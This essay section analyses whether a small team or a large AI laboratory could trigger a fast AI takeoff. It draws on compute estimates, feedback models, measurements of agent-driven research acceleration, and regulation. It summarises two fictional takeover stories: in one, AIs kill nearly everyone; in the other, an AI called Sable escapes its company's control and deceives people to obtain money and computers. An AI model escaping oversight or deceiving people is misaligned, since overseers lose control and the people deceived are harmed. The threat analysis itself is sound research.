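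The largest training run with a well-supported public estimate, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A computer running at 10^12 FLOP per second would take about 16 million years to complete that run. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought that the leading models of 2026 had used about 10^27 FLOP, which would double the time. The Grok 4 run would take longer than the universe has existed on a 1996 desktop, which is roughly ten thousand times slower.

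*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts the need for compute heavily against Yudkowsky, since anyone who believed him in 2008 would have been astonished by how much the next decade's progress required. Yudkowsky's answer, from his 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, is that the need for huge compute comes from the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and is not a basic fact about computer science. He thinks better researchers would have found a way to use less.

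No record of past training runs can refute this, because existing researchers designed all of them. But there is independent evidence that learning can take less compute. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain. At that rate, a person's first twenty years take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the compute used to train Grok 4. People also learn from far less text. The comparison is rough, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a hundred or more, and evolution had already shaped the brain's ability to learn. Still, the brain shows that a physical system can learn to do science with much less compute than a large laboratory uses.

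Even if a desktop computer needed no more computation than the brain to learn, it would take too long. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, a machine that does 10^12 would need 20,000 years to get through the same twenty years of learning. With an estimate of 10^13 for the brain, close to Moravec's, it would need 200 years. A basement project in 2008 therefore needed a method many times more efficient than the brain's, or far more hardware.

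Yudkowsky then conceded that researchers' limitations "are also facts and often stable ones". This matters for the small-team scenario because a small team's researchers would have limitations too.

### The way back to a small budget

A small team could also wait, since the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Ho points to gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a well-known test of general knowledge.

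Greenblatt's 3% estimate was for a team with fewer than 32 H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and developers typically get about 40% of a chip's top speed. In a year, 32 H100s would do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and about 1,250 times less than xAI used for Grok 4.

If efficiency triples every year, the team can close a 1,250-fold gap in about 6.5 years (log 1,250 / log 3). Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that would be early 2032.

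The result depends heavily on the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates that put the halving time of the compute requirement at six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measure different things. One concerns training compute, another is an informal guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a factor of three to better algorithms.

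Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher estimate on the cheapest model so far to reach each level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a gain of 4× a year for one family of models, with an interval of 1× to 10×, but had too little data to check its assumption that the gain is the same at every scale.

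| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Time to close a gap of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 15 years |
| 3× | Several middle estimates | 6.5 years |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, including data and later training | 3 years |
| 60× | MIRI, from the cheapest models at each level | 1 year and 9 months |

The faster rates may not apply to an isolated team. Cheap models often learn from the output of expensive ones, so a team that follows this path depends on the large laboratories. The calculation also assumes that the team uses the whole year's compute for one successful run. If it uses nine-tenths of that compute for experiments, the gap grows tenfold, which adds about two years at the threefold yearly rate. If chips get cheaper as well, so that the same money buys 40% more computing power each year, the original 6.5 years shrinks to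 about five.

The team could avoid the wait by renting more chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price in 2025, 32 H100s cost about $560,000 a year, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. A handful of people could in principle spend that much, but they would no longer be working with ordinary hardware.

After waiting 6.5 years, the team would have a model as good as Grok 4, a 2025 system that did not start an intelligence explosion. If the large laboratories' training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would be about 35,000 times as large by then. Growth that fast is unlikely to last that long, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* still projects a 15-fold increase between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even if training compute only doubled each year, the large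 laboratories would have 90 times as much after 6.5 years, and they could use all the published ideas that had helped the small team.

To catch up with the leaders, the team needs a gain that they don't have. Matching Grok 4 in 2025 with 32 chips would have required a private advantage of about 1,250 times in compute efficiency. The largest advantage that Mertens and colleagues found for any company was about 60 times, and it probably relied on other people's larger models. The transformer improved efficiency about 350 times at 2023 compute budgets, but Google had published it. By Carlsmith's estimate, the human brain learns with about 800 times less compute than Grok 4 did. A team that discovered how the brain learns and kept it secret would have nearly the advantage it needs.

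## Fast takeover when the leaders are large laboratories

To overtake the leading AI companies, a small team would need to use compute roughly a thousand times more efficiently than they do. A large laboratory, meaning a company that trains leading AI models and has thousands of staff and very large computing clusters, already has the compute. Several arguments against the small-team scenario lose their force when applied to such a company.

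### The five conditions again

A small team's success depended on a few insights being enough and on finding them first. A large laboratory can rely on thousands of modest improvements instead, because it can pay people to look for them and test them on large models. It can also use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own results private.

Hardware and content are no longer barriers to starting for a large laboratory. It owns or rents enormous numbers of chips, and its models have already learned from a large share of what people have written.

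A laboratory can also add contributors by running copies of its own model. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many copies on the same chips. If a hundred thousand copies write code, run experiments and report faults to one another, they can supply some of the small insights that Hanson expected from a large community, without anything leaving the company. They would still be less varied than a human community, because copies of one model share its blind spots.

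It is still hard for the company to keep its gains local. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which Hanson objected that a venture in the middle of a foom would have to "prevent other ventures from using its key innovation". The essay replies that a superintelligent AI could build a productive economy of its own from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. One commenter found this circular because the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead. Its superintelligence therefore can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth, or how they kept their secrets during that time.

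Another commenter thought the owners could easily fail to notice, because developers had no good way to measure a model's dangerous abilities during training and nothing that would stop the run automatically if those abilities appeared. That was a fair description of 2023, but measurement has improved a good deal since then, as the evidence below shows.

### A model of the feedback

Whether a laboratory's AI would take off depends on how quickly its improvements help produce further ones. Economists have a standard way to model this. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given computer, and let L be the amount of research labor. Then

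growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses this model and cites estimates by the economist Parker Whitfill of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, a company using human researchers needs about 65% more labor for every doubling of its software to maintain the same pace.

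Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better software lets the company run twice as many copies on the same chips, L doubles whenever A doubles. Replacing L with a multiple of A changes the growth rate to a constant times A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

With Whitfill's estimates, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.6 months, the third 3.5 months, and the tenth 16 days. All ten doublings take about two years and improve A a thousandfold.

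For a case on the other side, take the invented values λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Each doubling then lowers the growth rate by 13%. The second doubling takes about seven months and the tenth takes 21, so the same thousandfold improvement takes ten years, even though AI does all the work.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, provides another set of values. It uses an estimate by Erdil and colleagues that λ is about 1.25 times β for software in several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. To set its default β, it combines this ratio with a λ of 0.4, which gives 0.32.

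| Case | λ | β | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's estimates | 1.40 | 1.01 | +31% | 2 years |
| Values from *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | +6% | 3.9 years |
| Exact balance | equal to β | equal to λ | none | 5 years |
| Invented case | 0.80 | 1.00 | −13% | 10 years |

*GATE*'s ratio of 1.25 is not far below Whitfill's ratio of about 1.39, yet the improvement takes almost twice as long with *GATE*'s values. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how fast. This weakens Yudkowsky's old argument that a self-improving AI must either stall or explode. In this model, a fairly wide range of values gives people several years to follow what is happening.

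Taken literally, the model with Whitfill's values also reaches infinity after about 25 months. No software can do that, so the equation must fail at some point. Hanson's 2008 complaint about models with too few factors applies here too.

### Experiments need chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves out limits on compute and data for simplicity. But AI researchers need compute to run the experiments that show which ideas work, and a company can't make more chips by rewriting its software.

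How much this matters depends on how well labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can make up for the limit with enough labor. If σ is below 1, adding labor soon stops helping unless the laboratory also gets more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that when compute is fixed and σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves (β is negative). In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which hasn't happened.

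At σ = 1, labor counts only in proportion to its share of the research process. Greenblatt has proposed a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applying that labor share to Whitfill's λ lowers it from 1.40 to 0.77, which is below his β of 1.01, so the explosion becomes a slowdown. This calculation mixes numbers from two sources, so it is only an illustration, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on whether the model includes compute.

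In practice, compute also grows. With the same mixed numbers, a laboratory would need only about 30% more experimental compute per doubling of its software to keep growth from slowing. Leading companies have been adding chips much faster than that, so a shortage of experiments may limit a software-only explosion without preventing rapid progress overall.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the analysis suggested that labor can replace compute, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that leading companies need, suggested that it can't. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which version is right.

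Forecasters have had to use judgment to estimate how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does AI research. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden added an initial speed-up from automation, a penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and a limit on how good software can get. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Even ten years of progress in one is much slower than the original foom, though it fits within the two years that Yudkowsky allowed.

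### What agents already do

None of the AGI teams of the 2000s built a system that helped much with its own development. The large laboratories now use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, for AI research every day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finished research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

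Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment. When the company asked them about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with those ideas, but they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

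METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides a broader measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, and models usually finish them much sooner than people do.

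Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months in METR's original chart, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially in the update. Most of the tasks involved software and had answers that a computer could check. Models did worse on METR's tests of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

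Judgment matters for the feedback model because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure this skill separately from programming, using eight open-ended research problems such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, and the first AI then decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

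Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions as the models, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable results 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

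By this measure, doubling a researcher's skill helps as much as running the experiments on a chip twice as fast. The shortage of chips is therefore less of a barrier than it would be if AI could only write code faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and other results also call for caution. The quality of the final results, ignoring compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and its growth did not accelerate. In four of the problems, hiding the scoring rule from the models roughly halved their efficiency, though the sample was too small to be sure.

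Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 solutions submitted by models, and found no component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new either, so a short test on one chip may be a bad place to look for inventions. If progress mostly comes from many small improvements, as Hanson thought, agents that combine known methods well could contribute a great deal. But progress may instead depend on another breakthrough like the transformer, and agents haven't yet shown that they can produce one.

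### Whether development has sped up

An agent can succeed on tests without making a company faster, so METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and spoke to about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

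METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as saying that METR saw nothing that would stop the acceleration, but the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the result was high even by the standards of close followers of the subject.

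Other evidence from Anthropic supports this. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, and this compute causes part of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the rate of progress would take about a 3.5-fold increase in labor alone, or a doubling of both labor and experimental compute. Tadepalli concludes that less than half the acceleration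 is due to AI labor. If he is right, the feedback is real but weaker than METR's figure suggests, and a laboratory that couldn't get more chips would lose much of it.

Faster AI research might also take a long time to change anything outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI has effects, because hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work before they can benefit. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

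Their argument is strong for the economy but weaker for takeover, since an AI that breaks into computers or steals money doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The main disagreement is over how much it could gain that way before people responded, and knowing how fast research moves inside a laboratory doesn't settle that.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff depend on how quickly rivals can follow. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, but that estimate covers only released models. If the leader uses a new model internally for two or three months before releasing it, its lead over the best open models is perhaps half a year. Its lead over its closest rival is probably smaller, because that company has unreleased models too.

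These are short leads compared with what Yudkowsky had in mind. But a lead that stays the same in months can matter more if progress accelerates. In the feedback model with Whitfill's values, if a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's at the start and about 14 times as good by the end of the leader's tenth doubling. In the invented case, where progress slows, the advantage shrinks to about 1.1 times.

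Leaks and rediscovery therefore protect the rest of the world only if they happen faster than the leader improves. A delay of three months was short enough when software took half a year to double, but it would be far too long if software doubled every 16 days. This is one way a faster jump could also be more local, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected.

The leader could also pull ahead without an intelligence explosion. If a company started three months ahead and improved for a year at 1.9 times the old rate, while its rivals stayed at the old rate, it would end the year ahead by nearly 14 months of progress at the old rate. This assumes that the rivals gain nothing from AI agents, which OpenAI's figures make very unlikely. But a rival could still fall behind if it had fewer chips to run agents on.

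### Two stories from 2025

The best-known recent stories about AI takeover are set in a large company. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By late 2025 its data centers have the computing power of about 2.5 million H100 chips, roughly 78,000 times as many as Greenblatt allowed his small team.

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains a series of AI agents to do AI research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of an agent that programs better than any human. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but OpenBrain's progress becomes only about four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for experiments and better programming can help only so much. Later agents have better research judgment, and progress speeds up much further. In one ending, the AIs eventually kill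 nearly everyone.

Yudkowsky, too, has moved his takeover scenario from a small team to a large company. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell the story of an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on difficult mathematical problems. A team with 32 such chips would need more than eleven years for the same run. During the run, Sable forms plans of its own. It later escapes the company's control and gets money and computers by deceiving people. It becomes superintelligent only late in the story.

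| | The original small-team scenario | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI | A few researchers | OpenBrain, the leading American laboratory | Galvanic, an AI company |
| Hardware | A desktop computer or a cluster | The power of about 2.5 million H100s in late 2025 | 200,000 chips for the crucial run |
| Main cause of the rise | An AI that rewrites itself after its makers find a key insight | Many copies of AI agents doing AI research | A very long stretch of reasoning, followed by escape |
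| Role of rivals | Too far behind to matter | China steals a model and stays close | Other companies also train advanced AI |

Both stories are fiction, and their use of large companies is evidence only of what their authors now find plausible. This is a considerable change for Yudkowsky. The AI still outwits everyone, but its builders have a great deal of hardware and need no special understanding of intelligence.

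*AI 2027* also gave dates, which makes it easier to compare with events. According to Mowshowitz, the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This supports the scenario's account of how research speeds up, but it is little evidence about whether the AIs would turn against their developers.

### Warning signs, theft and law

Large laboratories are much easier to watch than a team in a basement, which could have succeeded before anyone outside had heard of it. Laboratories need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and they sell products that other people can test. There are also few enough companies capable of starting a rapid takeoff that a government could list them all.

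Some warning signs are therefore already available, but outsiders can't see them clearly. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of AI dramatically speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR could reach this view only because Anthropic let METR's staff see private data. The measured acceleration appears mainly in models that Anthropic had not released, so someone who tested only public products could have missed it.

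Misuse by insiders becomes a larger concern in a large laboratory. A small team in a basement might decide together what to do with a powerful AI. A laboratory has thousands of employees, most of whom don't know what its most advanced systems are doing, and a few executives or engineers could give those systems secret instructions. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee of company leaders and government officials controls the world's most powerful AIs. A small group can therefore end up with the kind of power Yudkowsky feared, even if thousands of people built the AI.

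A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the company's spending at almost no cost. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and wipe out much of its lead overnight. The thieves still need chips to run many copies, and researchers or capable agents to keep improving the model. Theft makes a takeoff less local, but it gives a powerful AI to someone who may take fewer precautions.

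Governments could limit a takeoff by restricting the supply of chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data center is hard to hide. Tadepalli thinks his result favors rules that limit compute for research, since a company can't entirely replace missing chips with AI labor. Such rules would do little against the method that Byrnes expects, which could run on one gaming graphics card.

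A law could also forbid the research itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, Reason magazine reported that November. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but neither proposal is law.

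The narrower ban would need a careful definition. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. A law that banned all such work would stop much of AI companies' current daily work. A law that banned only research without human supervision might let a company keep a person nominally in charge while agents did nearly everything.

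Some people inside the laboratories want limits as well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A voluntary slowdown is difficult when the nearest rival is a few months behind. Asking a handful of known companies to accept the same legal limit would be more practical than finding everyone who might be working in a basement.

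### Small teams with large budgets

Small teams still exist in AI, but those trying to build the most advanced systems now have a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had a reported staff of about 20, or roughly $150 million per employee. It had no products and disclosed almost nothing about its research, which makes it the closest example of the small, secretive project Yudkowsky described.

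The company's budget is far larger than a basement project's, though. At $2 per chip-hour, $3 billion would rent about 170,000 H100s for a year. That is enough to try an unusual idea at a serious scale, but not to keep up for long with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Secrecy has limits too. Meta hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025 after reportedly trying to buy the company.

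xAI took the other route. It began in 2023 with twelve founders and released Grok 4 two years later, by which time it had more than a thousand employees and one of the largest clusters in the world. Its success shows that a new team with enough money can catch up quickly, but it did so by becoming a large laboratory.

AI agents might let a team stay small for longer. Until recently, building leading models took more and more people. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors in 2020, and OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 listed nearly 300 contributors three years later. Agents can now do part of that work. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A ten-person start-up working the same way would spend about $6 million over 250 working days and get 57 workdays of agent activity every day. An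 agent's workday isn't worth as much as a skilled person's, but a team of a dozen people in the 2000s had no comparable help.

*TasteVal* suggests what such a team could do with modest hardware. Thirty-two H100s could run about 7,000 attempts like those of Opus 5.5 in a year, for about $2 million including the chips. Webmind might have used thousands of AI assistants to tune its settings. Hanson's objection that a small team has too few contributors is therefore much weaker than it was in 2008.

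But everyone can use the same agents, and the large laboratories have better ones they haven't released. A company with 100,000 chips for research could run about 3,000 times as many experiments as the team with 32. To get ahead, the small team would have to ask its agents better questions than the laboratories ask theirs, and answer them with experiments small enough for the team to run.
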